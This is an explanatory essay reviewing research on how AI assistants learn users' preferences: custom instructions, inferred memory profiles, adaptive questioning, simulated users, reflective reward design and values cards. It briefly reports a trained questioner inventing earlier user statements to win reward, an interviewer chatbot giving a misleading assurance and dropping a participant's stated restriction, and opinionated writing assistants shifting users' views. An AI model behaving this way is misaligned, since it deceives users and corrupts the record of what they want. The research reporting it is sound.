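Maria can write all three of her wishes in an empty text box. ChatGPT offers one called custom instructions, where users tell the chatbot what it should know about them and how they would like it to respond (OpenAI, *Personalizing ChatGPT*, 2026). According to OpenAI, these instructions can be up to 1,500 characters on the free plan and 5,000 on most paid plans. "My father's independence matters to me. Write to me briefly and frankly. Never write to my brother" takes about 100 characters. She can use the rest for requests that no menu offers, such as gentler messages after a fall, or no camera unless her father asks for one.

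To write good instructions, though, Maria has to foresee the cases in which the assistant will apply them. She wrote "briefly" with appointment reminders in mind, but when the pharmacist changes four of her father's doses at once, a brief message might leave one out. She may not have considered whether "never write to my brother" also forbids drafting a letter that she would send herself. The developer of a menu could test each option in many situations, but nobody has tested Maria's instructions.

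She also has to guess how the assistant will read her words, and people vary a lot in how they read such descriptions. Holter, Sevastjanova and colleagues (2026), in *Let Me Clarify*, call a description "soft" if it allows several valid interpretations. They collected 50 descriptions of a good school essay, from exact ("an essay should include an introduction, a body, and a conclusion") to vague ("the ideas should be well argued"). Then 62 people said how they would interpret or measure some of the descriptions and rated how soft others were.

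People tended to find a description softer when others had interpreted it in more distinct ways (correlation 0.73). Two researchers sorted the interpretations into groups by meaning. They mostly agreed on how many groups there were, but agreed poorly on which interpretations meant the same thing (0.24 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

Writing more can make a description vaguer. Participants also followed short dialogues in which someone explained a description further, and rated its softness after each turn on a scale from 1 to 5. When every turn narrowed the meaning, softness fell by 1.9 points on average. When a later turn brought in a new aspect, it rose by 0.7. When a later turn contradicted an earlier one, softness fell from 3.0 to 2.0 and then rose to 3.5, so the description ended up vaguer than it began. Maria could make her instructions vaguer in the same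 way by adding "but be kind about Dad" to "be frank". The assistant would then be unable to tell which instruction comes first when it has to report that he can't live alone any more.

Holter and colleagues built Attrify, a tool that works out with the user what a quality means. The user describes the quality, for example "takes a clear stance". A language model writes ten ways of checking an essay for it, and the tool estimates its softness from how much the ten differ. If they differ a lot, the tool asks the user to be more specific. Otherwise it writes a small program to measure the quality and explains in plain words what the program does. The user can then accept the program, reject it or ask for changes.

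In the main study, 32 people recruited online spent 15 minutes with Attrify and 15 minutes with an ordinary chatbot that could write the same kind of program. They had to define what mattered to them in a collection of student essays. Some found Attrify's questions useful, including one who said it had made them think about the difference between small grammar mistakes and errors that affect clarity. Another complained that it kept going back to facts and structure, "which isn't how I know a piece is honest".

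The questionnaire showed no significant difference between the two tools. Asked which they would use again, 16 people chose the chatbot, 12 chose Attrify and 4 had no preference. But 20 of the 28 with a preference chose the tool they had used second, so these choices are weak evidence either way. Attrify's questions didn't reliably make descriptions clearer. Its own softness score went up after 46% of answers and down after 48%. When one participant explained "strong reasoning" in increasing detail, adding empirical evidence and peer-reviewed sources, the score rose from 39 to 62 out of 100.

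The programs were often crude. Across both tools, 63% relied on fixed lists of words, and 38% scored more than half of a sample of 200 essays at zero. Yet people accepted about nine in ten of the programs they were offered. A program for "frank" that counted words like "honestly" would score "Honestly, everything's fine" highly, and Maria might well accept it if she only read a description saying it measures directness. Accepting a program is therefore poor evidence that it matches what the person meant. Holter and colleagues didn't check that match independently, but they plan to.

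A language model can read Maria's own sentences without a word list, but it can use them clumsily. When Xu and colleagues put people's general beliefs about the world into the prompt, 78% of the resulting texts recited those beliefs, whatever the topic. In one case, the prompt described a person as seeing the world as a safe place, and the model wrote in praise of modern medicine, although the person thought that modern treatments often create as many problems as they solve. Current models are far more capable than the one tested, but they are still known to read too much into stored facts, especially facts the assistant has collected itself.

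### Profiles that the assistant writes

Many assistants now build a profile of the user without asking for one. They save facts from past chats, and some also search a person's email and photos. In January 2026 Google launched such a feature, Personal Intelligence, for its Gemini assistant. In *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence*, the Google executive Josh Woodward (2026) describes asking Gemini for his family minivan's tyre size. Gemini found it and also suggested all-weather tyres, because Google Photos held pictures of the family's road trips to Oklahoma.

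This is a good argument for inferring a profile from behaviour. Woodward had no form to fill in, and few people would think of writing "we drive to Oklahoma" in a box for standing instructions. An inferred profile also avoids some weaknesses of questionnaires, because it draws on what people did in real situations with something at stake. It can be updated as people's lives change, whereas many people will write their instructions once and forget them.

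But the assistant still has to guess at people's motives. Woodward gives the example of a man with hundreds of photos of himself at a golf course. Gemini might conclude that he loves golf, when he loves his son, who plays. More photos would only make the wrong conclusion look more certain, but a single question to the man would correct it.

*Building Personal Intelligence* (Venkatachary, 2026) lists other mistakes known to Google. Gemini may assume that a user who bought heavy metal tickets for a brother likes the music too, or suggest an anniversary dinner with a former partner. It may also plan a trip to Australia around coffee shops because the user likes coffee, which Google calls "tunnel vision". Google doesn't say how often these mistakes happen.

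Some users have had similar trouble with other chatbots. The Hindustan Times' *Your Chatbot Has a Long Memory. That Isn't Always a Good Thing*, reprinted from the Wall Street Journal, describes Brian Del Rosario, a software engineer who told his chatbot about his divorce so that it would leave his wife out of a trip. The chatbot then brought up the divorce when he asked about his schedule and when he complained about work. He still values the memory when it works, such as when the chatbot remembers that his children need car seats. The article also warns that a chatbot may take a parent's question about a child's ADHD symptoms as a sign that the parent has ADHD. These are a few people's stories and a journalist's examples, so they don't show how common such problems are.

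Maria is a hard case for this approach, because most of what she does with her assistant is for somebody else. She looks up walking frames, asks about memory loss and buys large-print crosswords. An assistant that took all this as information about her would start recommending chair exercises. It might also wrongly infer that she puts safety first, because she has paid for grab rails, a pill alarm and extra carer visits. The evidence that she values independence is mostly in what she decided against, like the camera, and a decision not to buy something rarely leaves a record.

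Users can correct these profiles. Woodward suggests telling Gemini "I don't like golf", and the big chatbots all have some way to view, edit or delete what they have stored. But Venkatachary admits that Gemini sometimes overlooks corrections, so someone who has said they don't usually eat steak may get a steakhouse recommendation a week later. Other mistakes are hard to spot. If Maria once mentions that money is tight, the assistant might start suggesting cheaper, less flexible care agencies, and she could take this for neutral advice. Google says Gemini tries to show which personal information it has used, which should make such mistakes easier to spot.

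Assistants could also ask before they save a guess. Maria could answer "Is the walking frame for you or for someone else?" in a second, and her answer would prevent a series of bad suggestions. She wouldn't put up with a question like that about every purchase, so the assistant would have to ask only about guesses that would change a lot of its later advice, such as those about her health or family.

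## Questions chosen by the system

An assistant that can ask only a few questions needs a way to choose them. A questionnaire puts the same list to everyone, but in adaptive questioning a program picks each question in light of the answers so far. The program:

1. starts with a guess about the person, in the form of several possible profiles with a probability for each;
2. scores the questions it could ask by how much the answer should narrow the guess;
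3. asks the question with the highest score;
4. raises the probability of the profiles that fit the answer and lowers the others;
5. repeats steps 2 to 4 until even the best question would add little, or until it runs out of questions.

### How much an answer should narrow the guess

The usual score in step 2 is expected information gain, which is the uncertainty before a question minus the average uncertainty after the answer. The formula −Σ p log₂ p gives the uncertainty in bits, where p is the probability of each profile. Four equally likely profiles amount to 2 bits, because two well-chosen yes/no questions can single out one of the four.

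Suppose Maria's assistant considers four profiles equally likely, because she may want short or long messages and frank or gentle ones. It could ask:

- "Should I keep messages short?" Two profiles say yes and two say no. Either answer leaves two profiles, or 1 bit, so the gain is 1 bit.
- "Do you want messages that are both short and frank?" Only one profile says yes. A yes leaves no uncertainty, but a no, which is three times as likely, leaves three profiles, or 1.58 bits. On average 1.19 bits remain, so the gain is 0.81.

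The second question could settle everything at once, but it usually doesn't.

People also don't always answer the same question the same way. If Maria gives her usual answer only 86% of the time, as people did on some of the harder kidney pairs, a yes to the first question doesn't rule out the long profiles. It leaves each short profile at 43% and each long one at 7%. The first question's expected gain falls from 1 bit to about 0.42, and the second's falls from 0.81 to 0.32. After the yes, the program would do better to ask about frankness, with an expected gain of 0.42 bits, than to repeat the question about length, with an expected gain of 0.21.

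The number of bits a question yields doesn't measure how important the answer is. De Lima and Yang (2026), in *On Open-Ended Information Seeking for Information Elicitation Agents*, give the example of a recruiter who can learn one bit by asking either whether a candidate would relocate or whether she prefers coffee to tea. An older measure, the value of information, accounts for importance. It is the best result the system can expect after hearing the answer, minus the best it can expect without asking.

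Suppose the assistant has to book one of two care agencies for Maria, and the right one is worth 10 to her and the wrong one nothing. If it has no idea which she prefers, guessing is worth 5 on average. A reliable answer from her raises that to 10, so the question is worth 5. A question about date formats, where the right choice is worth 1, is worth only 0.5, though the answer to either question provides one bit of information.

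Now suppose the assistant is already 90% sure of the agency, and Maria gives her usual answer 86% of the time. Her answer would still yield 0.16 bits, but the question would not help the assistant choose, because even if she named the other agency, the first would still be more likely, at 59%.

The drawback is that someone has to assign a numerical value to each outcome, and De Lima and Yang point out that there may be no particular decision to improve in an open-ended interview. VISTA, Xu and colleagues' survey system, is a compromise because it requires only a list of answers to predict, without a value for each.

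### Letting a language model ask

A program can calculate these scores only if someone has listed the possible profiles and questions. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2025) replaced both lists with a language model, in a method they call generative active task elicitation. They told GPT-4 what it should find out, gave it the conversation so far, and asked for the most informative next question, in plain words and without asking too much at once. The model didn't calculate information gain, and it based its guess about the person on its own interpretation of the conversation.

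They tried three versions. In one, GPT-4 asked open questions, such as which hobbies a person enjoys and why. In another it asked yes/no questions, and in the third it made up cases to judge, such as an article on fusion cooking that the person might or might not want to read. The 388 participants, most of them recruited through Prolific, each did one of three tasks:

- saying which online articles they would like to read;
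- saying when it is morally acceptable to steal a loaf of bread;
- saying what a valid email address looks like.

Most of them answered questions for five minutes. A comparison group of 86 people spent up to five minutes writing down their preferences, much as Maria does in her box for standing instructions. Everyone then judged new cases: 16 articles, 28 situations involving bread or 54 possible email addresses. GPT-4 read what each person had written and estimated how likely they were to say yes to each case. The main score compared the probability GPT-4 gave to the person's real answer with the probability it gave before it knew anything about them, and methods that improved the estimate sooner scored higher.

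Open questions gave better predictions than people's own descriptions for articles and email addresses, and did about as well for the bread question. In the email task, the written descriptions made GPT-4's predictions slightly worse than having no information, so the advantage of open questions there is less impressive than it sounds. One person wrote that an address should end in .com or co.uk, then accepted one ending in .edu. Only the made-up cases gave clearly better predictions than having no information in that task. The advantage of asking was also less reliable when Li and colleagues compared only the predictions after the full five minutes, so part of the advantage was that asking improved predictions sooner.

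People who wrote descriptions tended to overestimate how much they had covered. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated their coverage of their own taste in articles at 5.3 before seeing the test cases and 3.9 afterwards. For the bread, the rating fell from 5.4 to 4.8.

Participants who answered questions said the chatbot had raised points they hadn't considered, more so for the bread and the email addresses than for the articles. People generally know what they like to read, but few have asked themselves whether a starving person may take bread that would otherwise go to waste. Participants found that answering questions took no more effort than writing a description, and often less. Yes/no questions and made-up cases were the easiest to answer, but another format predicted best.

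GPT-4 dates from 2023. A current model would probably ask better questions, but it would also make better use of what people write unprompted, so the gap could grow or shrink.

### Tests on simulated users

Many later studies replace the person with a language model that answers from a written profile. Simulated users are cheap, and researchers can compare what the system learned with the profile.

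In *PrefDisco*, a different group, Li, Bose and colleagues (2025), tested whether models ask questions, and whether the questions are good. They invented 100 people, each of whom cared about only some of the 20 to 25 qualities an answer might have, such as plain language or reassurance. Then 21 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic worked on ten kinds of task and could ask up to five questions before answering. A score of 0 meant the answer suited the person no better than a generic one, and 100 meant it suited them as well as if the model had seen their whole profile.

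In 61 of the 210 combinations of model and task (29%), the score was below zero, meaning the attempt to personalise backfired. The best score was 40. The models asked only about one and a half questions on average, and asking more was associated with better scores (correlation 0.45). But when the researchers fixed the number of questions, extra ones helped on social reasoning and hurt on maths and science. The models also solved fewer problems correctly when they had a profile to follow, even if they got it without asking (61.8%, against 65.2% with no profile). These models are from 2024 and 2025, so the scores are a poor guide to current models.

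Bose, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning*, returned to using explicit probabilities. Their program first learns from many complete profiles which preferences tend to go together. It then asks a new user about five of 15 qualities and predicts the rest. In one example, the program next asks about formal definitions if the user rejects a conversational tone, and about humour if the user wants one.

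The program's answers scored 80.8 on average, where 100 again means having the full profile. Assuming that everyone has the average profile, without asking anything, scored 75.5, so the five questions added only about five points. A language model with 8 billion parameters, trained by trial and error to ask good questions, scored 68.5. Five adaptively chosen questions did as well as six random ones. Most of the program's success came from knowing what people in general want, which doesn't help much if Maria is unusual.

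The order of questions can matter too. In *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models*, Montazeralghaem, Boutilier and colleagues (2025) trained a model to ask about general tastes before particular ones, such as favourite film genres before directors. They removed details from complete profiles, starting with the most specific, and taught the model to ask for those details in reverse order. They tested the model on simulated users.

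Simulated users are poor substitutes for real ones in several ways. *AutoSim* (2026) found that a simulated searcher wrote 37.5 words per message, against 12.8 for real people, and that rewording its instructions didn't make it behave like them. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), 49% of GPT-4o's turns as a simulated customer were polite, against 15.3% of real customers' turns. The paper concludes that such users give assistants an "easy mode". *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) found a large gap between real users and 24 simulators in coding and writing.

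Simulated users can also be too obliging. When Bose and colleagues tried a more cooperative simulated user, the model trained by trial and error learned to invent earlier statements by the user, and the simulated user accepted them. Their main tests used a simulated user that gave minimal answers.

For research on values, the bigger problem is that a simulated user has a complete profile before the first question. It can't discover during a conversation that it cares about something, as Maria might when the assistant mentions a kitchen camera. When Li and colleagues compared simulated and real participants in the GATE experiments, the simulated ones gave a fair idea of which methods worked best for articles and email addresses, but not for the moral question about the bread.

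### Tests on real people

In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (October 2026), M R, Cherep and colleagues trained a small language model on simulated users and then tried it on real ones. They removed some of the details from descriptions of photographs, and the model questioned a simulated user who had the full description. Its reward was the share of missing details it included in its final description, so it learned to ask questions that would improve that description.

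With a patient simulated user and one question for each missing detail, the trained model recovered 78% of the details and the untrained model recovered 28%. Both recovered about 14% without asking anything, so training had improved the questions rather than the guesses. When the trained model could decide for itself when to stop, it asked too few questions and recovered 7 to 13 percentage points less.

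Then 76 people each tried to recreate six photographs. They described each photograph, answered up to 15 questions, and could stop at any time. Another program drew a picture from the assistant's final description. Each person used the trained model for three photographs and the untrained one for the other three.

| Average per photograph | Untrained | Trained |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Questions answered | 4.9 | 2.8 |
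| Words in the conversation | 195 | 267 |
| Minutes taken | 8.9 | 7.3 |

With the trained model, people answered fewer but longer questions, wrote longer replies, and ended up with pictures closer to the originals. The improvement was much smaller than in the simulations. On a similarity scale where 1 is a perfect match, the trained model beat the untrained one by 0.014 to 0.034 with real people and by 0.040 to 0.195 with simulated ones. This may be partly because the real participants wrote their own first descriptions, while the simulated requests had details removed on purpose.

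The task was also easier than stating a preference, because people could look at the photograph the whole time. Maria has no picture of the right nursing home to check her answers against. M R and colleagues acknowledge that many tasks involve uncertain or changing preferences, and that a closer match doesn't show that people are more satisfied.

### When no profile fits

The calculation can only consider profiles that someone has listed. If Maria wants frank messages about appointments and gentle ones about her father's health, none of the assistant's four profiles fits her. The probabilities still have to add up to 100%, so after a few answers the assistant may assign almost all of the probability to a wrong profile.

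A model that asks open questions isn't limited to a fixed list, but it can still get stuck on one topic. Li and colleagues also tried Mixtral, an open model, as the questioner. One participant mentioned liking post-apocalyptic fiction, and Mixtral asked question after question about it. More than ten turns later, the participant asked to talk about running instead, and Mixtral asked whether running could help people prepare for emergencies.

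The choice of model also matters. De Lima and Yang had 11 models rate whether a piece of information was worth pursuing for a given purpose, and the models often disagreed. When the purpose was to learn about views on collectivism, some gave an argument about multi-party systems nearly the top score and others gave it almost zero. Someone using an assistant built on one model may therefore never get a question that an assistant built on another would have asked first.

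Designers can leave more room for unexpected answers by starting with a broad question, adding a "none of these" option, or treating contradictory answers as a sign that a profile is missing. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) address a related problem, a confident but wrong starting guess, in robot arms that learn tasks from demonstrations. Someone showing a robot how to carry coffee may keep the cup away from a laptop but forget to keep it away from people, so the robot starts with a misleading estimate of how much distance from people matters.

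Merker and colleagues' program detects which points the person neglected, discards its guess about those, and keeps the rest. In simulations it scored 13% higher after five questions than the standard method, which used early questions to correct the bad guess. When the program wrongly discarded a good guess, it started from a worse position. Similarly, an assistant that had concluded from Maria's grab rails that she puts safety first could drop that conclusion and ask her instead.

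### When the question shapes the answer

The calculation is based on the assumption that an answer reveals a preference the person already had. That was often not the case in *Elicitive User Interfaces* (Kim, Xia and colleagues, 2026), a study in which 12 people used an AI system to build small interfaces for tasks such as planning and learning. The system put questions and alternative designs on the page. Of the 169 preferences that participants rated, 63% had emerged when they saw the question or alternative, and the rest were already on their minds. When people acted on a preference on the page, they picked one of the alternatives shown 79% of the time. Such questions are useful because they helped people think of things they would have missed, but they also give whoever writes the alternatives a lot of influence.

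A program can allow for random mistakes, as in the 86% example, but not for a bias that nobody has measured. If every question about the kitchen camera begins by mentioning Maria's father's falls, each answer may make the assistant more certain that she puts safety first.

Even neutral questions can produce misleading answers. In the email task, someone answered no when asked whether an address should contain a full stop after the @ sign, and later accepted "user@domain.edu". Li and colleagues call the answer noisy, and it misled GPT-4o when they used that model to make the predictions. But the person may have meant only that a full stop isn't required, in which case the two answers agree.

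Li and colleagues also checked whether talking to the chatbot had changed people's views. The people who had answered its questions said yes to the test cases about as often as those who had written their own descriptions. This suggests that the chatbot didn't shift views overall, but it could have changed individual people's views in opposite directions that cancelled out. Designers could also ask about the same trade-off from both sides and discuss it with the person if their preference reverses. Bose and colleagues say their method doesn't help people form preferences they haven't yet considered.

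### Questions people can answer and don't mind

A system that asks whatever question it can least predict the answer to may choose bad questions for a non-expert. It would favour asking Maria to choose between two drafts she finds equally good, since her choice would be random. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) describes how some earlier methods ended up asking people to choose between equally good or equally bad options.

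Choosing questions by expected information gain avoids those the person could only answer by guessing, if the program's model of her is right. If she would answer at random whichever profile is true, her answer can't favour any profile, and the gain is zero. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, used expected information gain to teach robots, and report that it produced easier questions and faster learning in simulations and with real users.

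The calculation accounts only for the difficulty that someone has built into it. It will miss that Maria can't compare two care contracts in legal language unless its model of her includes more wavering on such contracts. One remedy is to describe each option by only a few features. In preliminary tests, *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models* (2024) found that showing two of ten features per option best balanced people's effort against the information gained from their answers.

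The system can also tell people what it is unsure about. In Merker and colleagues' study with 12 people, a short note naming the point in doubt made questions easier to answer and their purpose clearer. It also improved what the robot learned. However, the researchers had told the program which point was in doubt, so the study didn't test whether it could find that out itself. The notes didn't suit everyone, and one participant "liked balancing" the points themselves. Participants also didn't feel significantly better able to tell the robot what it needed to learn.

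People may not want to answer a question just because it is informative. In *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026), a human judge compared pairs of questions and agreed with the information-gain ranking in 153 of 200 cases. That is decent support for information gain as a measure of informativeness, though it comes from one graduate-level judge who didn't have to answer the questions.

In *What Makes a Question Curious?* (2026), 50 people compared direct answers with replies that asked a question to stir curiosity, and most often preferred the direct answer. They were more open to questions when they had asked for advice or were working on something creative. The questions were meant to get people thinking rather than to learn their preferences, so the result may not apply to an assistant that asks questions in order to give better help.

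Kim and colleagues found that how welcome questions were varied more between people (43% of the variation) than between tasks (4%). But with 12 people and three sessions each, chance alone would put about 31% of the variation between people, and none of these differences was statistically significant. There is somewhat better evidence that each person is consistent, since how welcome people found questions in the first two sessions predicted how they felt in the third (correlation 0.69). A system might therefore learn how often to ask Maria, but it should still ask before booking a care agency she may not want, however much she dislikes questions. One participant in the study asked for better questions rather than more of them.

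## Interviews that ask for reasons

Some researchers have language models interview people about their reasons. When Maria clicks on a blunt draft, the tool doesn't record why, and when she fills in a box for standing instructions, she has to think of everything herself. In an interview she can explain her reasons in her own words, and the model can ask about things she hasn't mentioned. People often form a preference while answering, so the conversation may also help her work out what she thinks, but some of what she says may come from the model.

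### A conversation as the scoring rule

Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, present Interactive-Reflective Dialogue Alignment, a system for people who know nothing about machine learning. The user names a value that a software agent should show, such as respect. Then:

1. The program sorts a large collection of recordings of the agent's behaviour into groups of similar ones, and shows the user a typical recording from each group.
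2. The user says whether the agent behaved respectfully in each recording, and why, in one to three sentences.
3. A language model guesses which features of the behaviour the user relied on, and suggests others to consider.
4. The user says whether the guess is right and whether the other features matter. Anyone who has changed their mind can go back and comment on the recordings again.
5. The model judges new recordings by what the user has said so far, and asks about the one it is least sure of. It adds the answer to the conversation and repeats this step until it is sure enough about all of them.

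The program measures certainty by comparing the probabilities that the model gives to "respectful" and "disrespectful". It would ask about a recording split 55% to 45% before one split 99% to 1%. This is simpler than calculating how much an answer should narrow the guess, but the model may be unsure about a case because the user is unsure too.

Suppose Maria used such a system to explain what she means by independence. It might show her an assistant booking a carer to cut up her father's food, ordering a kitchen camera and opening a taxi account for him. She might write that the camera was wrong because nobody had asked him. The model could then guess that she cares about his consent, and ask whether it also matters that he can undo the decision. She may never have put it that way, but she would see at once that it does, because he can send the carer away but wouldn't know how to turn off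 the camera.

For each new case, the model reads the whole conversation with her and a description of the case, then decides whether the behaviour fits her idea of independence. The conversation therefore serves as a reward model for one person. Because the system doesn't reduce her answers to a list or a set of weights, it keeps any reasons and exceptions she mentioned. However, an agent in training may need millions of judgements, and Blair and colleagues say that asking a language model for each one could become too expensive.

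### Two small studies

In the first study, 21 people from the University of Waterloo in Canada taught the system what respect meant to them. They were 18 to 39 years old, and more than half were unfamiliar with reinforcement learning. They watched an agent move around a small grid of four orchards, each with its own owner, where it could pick apples or collect rubbish. Their conversations with the system took 16 minutes on average. Afterwards each participant labelled 50 recordings as respectful or not. The researchers used 30 of these to train ordinary neural networks for comparison, and the other 20 to test how well each method predicted the person's labels.

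People disagreed a lot about what respect was. An earlier paper on the same studies, Blair, Larson and Law's *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment* (2024), lists 12 features that participants used, such as whether the agent stayed in its own orchard or entered someone else's while the owner was away. One participant relied on a single feature and three relied on seven. Only one pair of participants used the same set. A network trained on everyone's labels, 630 in total, scored only 48% on a measure where guessing scores 50%.

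The system scored 68%. A version without reflection, which used people's comments on the recordings but not the exchange about the model's guesses, scored 59%. Networks trained on 30 labels per person also scored 59%, whereas the system used only four recordings with comments from each person.

In the second study, nine people from the same university decided what a self-driving car should do in accidents where somebody was bound to be hurt. The system predicted 65% of their decisions with reflection and 53% without it, a difference of two or three correct answers out of 20. There were two options to choose from, so the version without reflection did only slightly better than guessing. These participants agreed with each other more than the first group had. Simple networks with 30 labels per person scored 79%, though they had the advantage of receiving each accident as a list of 26 numbers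 prepared by the researchers.

The participants were all young and from one university, and the nine in the second study were more familiar with reinforcement learning than the first group, so the results are weak evidence about non-experts in general. The models are also old. The 2025 paper lists gpt-3.5 as the system's model, while the 2024 paper reports that GPT-4 Turbo guessed people's reasons. A current model would probably do better both with and without reflection, so the gap between the two could be larger or smaller today.

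Another reason for caution is that participants labelled the test cases after the conversation. In interviews, at least five of the 21 said that the model's guesses and suggestions had led them to clarify or revise their idea of respect. If a suggestion changed what someone meant by respect, their labels would have moved towards it, and the system would have predicted those labels better partly because it had influenced them. According to the 2024 paper, the version without reflection had only the comments people made before they saw any suggestions. The researchers could have measured how much of the gain came from this influence if participants had also labelled some recordings before the conversation.

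### Values cards

Blair and colleagues wanted to record one person's view. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) developed Moral Graph Elicitation, described in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, to produce a record that many people could accept as a target for training a general model.

They take their definition of a value from the philosopher Charles Taylor, for whom values are criteria that people use in choosing and that are not merely a means to something else. If you are looking for a restaurant where you can reconnect with an old friend, you need one that is open, and you want one where the two of you can talk intimately. Being open is only a means to having dinner, but intimacy is part of what you care about in the friendship, so only intimacy counts as a value. Similarly, Maria wants a care agency that answers the phone on Sundays and lets her father decide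 when to get up. Only letting her father decide is a value in Taylor's sense.

To make values more specific, Klingefjord and colleagues ask what a person pays attention to when choosing. Two people who both value honesty may look for different things. One may think about how strong the evidence for a statement is, and the other about how the listener might misunderstand it. Each would get a separate values card, with a title, a short summary and a list of things to look for. Maria's card might read:

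**Running his own day**

Arrange my father's care so that he stays in charge of his day.

- DECISIONS he can still make, even if someone else would make them faster
- HELP he can refuse or send away
- MOMENTS when a safety measure would mean that someone is watching him
- RISKS he understands and has chosen to take

This card is more useful to an assistant than the word "independence" or a 6 for self-direction on a questionnaire. It gives the assistant a reason to suggest an alarm that her father can press himself before suggesting a camera. But the card doesn't settle what to do if he keeps falling and refuses to wear the alarm.

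In the trial, GPT-4 conducted the interviews. Participants chose one of three divisive questions that someone might put to ChatGPT. The questions concerned a Christian girl considering an abortion, a parent whose ten-year-old refused to do his homework, and the weapons used by the rioters of 6 January 2021. The chatbot asked what ChatGPT should consider in its reply. Many people answer with a rule or a slogan, so the chatbot could ask what good thing the rule protects, when the person had lived by it, or who they admired for doing so. After checking that the person's criteria weren't merely instrumental, it produced a card, which the participant could ask it to change. Klingefjord and colleagues report that 97% of participants received a card.

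### Which card is wiser

People then compare cards by judging which value is wiser, rather than voting for the one they prefer. GPT-4 writes short stories about someone who used to base choices on one card and now bases them on another, and participants say whether that person has become wiser. A value counts as wiser in a given situation if it clarifies what was important about the old value, or balances it with something else that matters, so that the person no longer needs the old one.

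In one story about the homework, someone shifts from instilling discipline to sparking curiosity. They realise that they wanted discipline to bring a sense of achievement and personal growth, and that curiosity can be a better way to get there. Participants agreed that this shift was a gain in wisdom. They did not judge sparking curiosity to be wiser than fostering a healthy family environment, or the reverse, since each matters in its own way.

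When a majority agrees, the program draws an arrow from the old card to the new one, but only for that kind of situation. The arrows form a network called a moral graph. Klingefjord and colleagues find the leading cards with PageRank, an algorithm first used to rank web pages. A card ranks high if arrows point to it from other high-ranking cards, so a vote for curiosity over discipline also helps any card that people consider wiser than curiosity.

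The trial involved 500 people, chosen to match the US population in age, sex and political affiliation. Participants took a median of 15 minutes, and the trial produced 85 cards and 100 arrows. Of the participants, 89.1% felt that the process represented them well, and 89% called the result fair, even if their own card hadn't ranked highest.

The 89% who called the result fair had judged only a small part of the network. Each participant saw their own card next to one that others considered wiser and one that others considered less wise, and said whether their card was in a fair position. The 89.1% figure is encouraging, but people may easily recognise themselves in a card that lists only criteria they consider part of living well.

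Klingefjord and colleagues also hoped that the method would bring out relevant experience without anyone having to pick experts. They found 60 conversations in which a participant mentioned having had or considered an abortion. The most common card, "Informed Autonomy", came up in 22% of these conversations and rose in the ranking as more comparisons came in. This is a promising example, but it is only one card on one question. They did not train a model with the method, so the paper has no evidence on whether people would prefer such a model.

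The stories are a weak point because each argues for moving from one value to another, and GPT-4 could argue as easily for the reverse. It could write about a daughter who cared only about keeping her father safe, until she realised that safety was supposed to let him live his own life. It could also write about a daughter who let him run his own day, until he broke his hip and she saw how little independence he had in hospital. Many readers would probably agree that both daughters had become wiser. Unless some participants read the story in each direction, majority agreement may only reflect how convincing the story was. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4's biases could affect the result, and suggest replacing the invented stories with real ones from users.

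### From cards to "thick" models

The designers of the cards developed the idea further with a larger group, including Tan Zhi-Xuan, who had criticised preferences as a "thin" concept. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Tan and colleagues (2025) argue that AI systems and institutions need "thick" models of value, which have rules about what can count as a value and how values fit together. They compare these rules to a grammar, which limits how people can form sentences but not what they can talk about.

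Researchers who use interviews that ask for reasons criticise two common alternatives. Preferences mix values with impulses, addictions and social pressure, so someone who puts career before family looks the same whether they are ambitious or afraid of their boss. Plain text lets people write what they mean, but it also lets in slogans and statements too vague to use, such as "The AI should be fun" from a public consultation on rules for a chatbot.

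A thick model could accept only criteria that people consider part of living well, as the cards do. It could also require that a value come from choices people have actually faced, or that it be useful from more than one point of view. Some models would go further and test whether a value improves on an earlier one. For example, someone torn between honesty and tact may settle on respect for the listener, which explains when each should come first.

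Rules about what counts as a value can also exclude something a person means. For example, Maria says that the assistant must never write to her brother. The interviewer, trained to look for the values behind rules, asks what good thing this one protects. She says that family quarrels upset her father, and the resulting card lists "moments when contact could upset him". Because the card records her reason but not her rule, an assistant that follows it may decide that a cheerful birthday message to her brother would upset nobody.

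Edelman and colleagues describe thick models as "still mostly theoretical", with few working examples. They also warn that after a long conversation with an AI system, it is hard to distinguish preferences people would have stated themselves from suggestions they accepted. The warning is about systems that store values as plain text, but it could also apply to a chatbot interview that ends in a card.

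### When the interviewer supplies the answer

Klingefjord and colleagues published one of their interviews in full. The participant, a Christian, began by writing that abortion was murder. After several questions, the chatbot showed her a card called "Religious Adherence", under which ChatGPT should help users follow their own religious beliefs. She said this was exactly right as long as the user was a Christian, because encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist in their faith would violate hers. The chatbot assured her that the card wouldn't guide ChatGPT's conversations with everyone, and asked whether she was satisfied with it as it was. She said no. When it asked again, this time only about her own conversations with ChatGPT, she replied, "Yes but only with fellow Christians." The chatbot thanked her for submitting her value and ended the interview, although the card didn't mention this restriction.

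The assurance was also misleading, because the cards were meant to build a shared target for a model that everyone would use. Blair and colleagues' system would at least have kept her reservation on record, because the model rereads the whole conversation. A card is easier to check and share than a full conversation, but it can leave out the sentence that mattered most to the person.

This participant noticed the problem and objected, but people may not object if they adopt the model's idea and come to think of it as their own. The best evidence that this happens comes from experiments with writing assistants that suggest how to continue a text. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), people wrote about social media, some with an assistant that favoured one side. In a survey afterwards, opinion was evenly balanced among people who hadn't used such an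 assistant, with 33% saying that social media was not good for society. Of those whose assistant had favoured social media, 45% said it was good.

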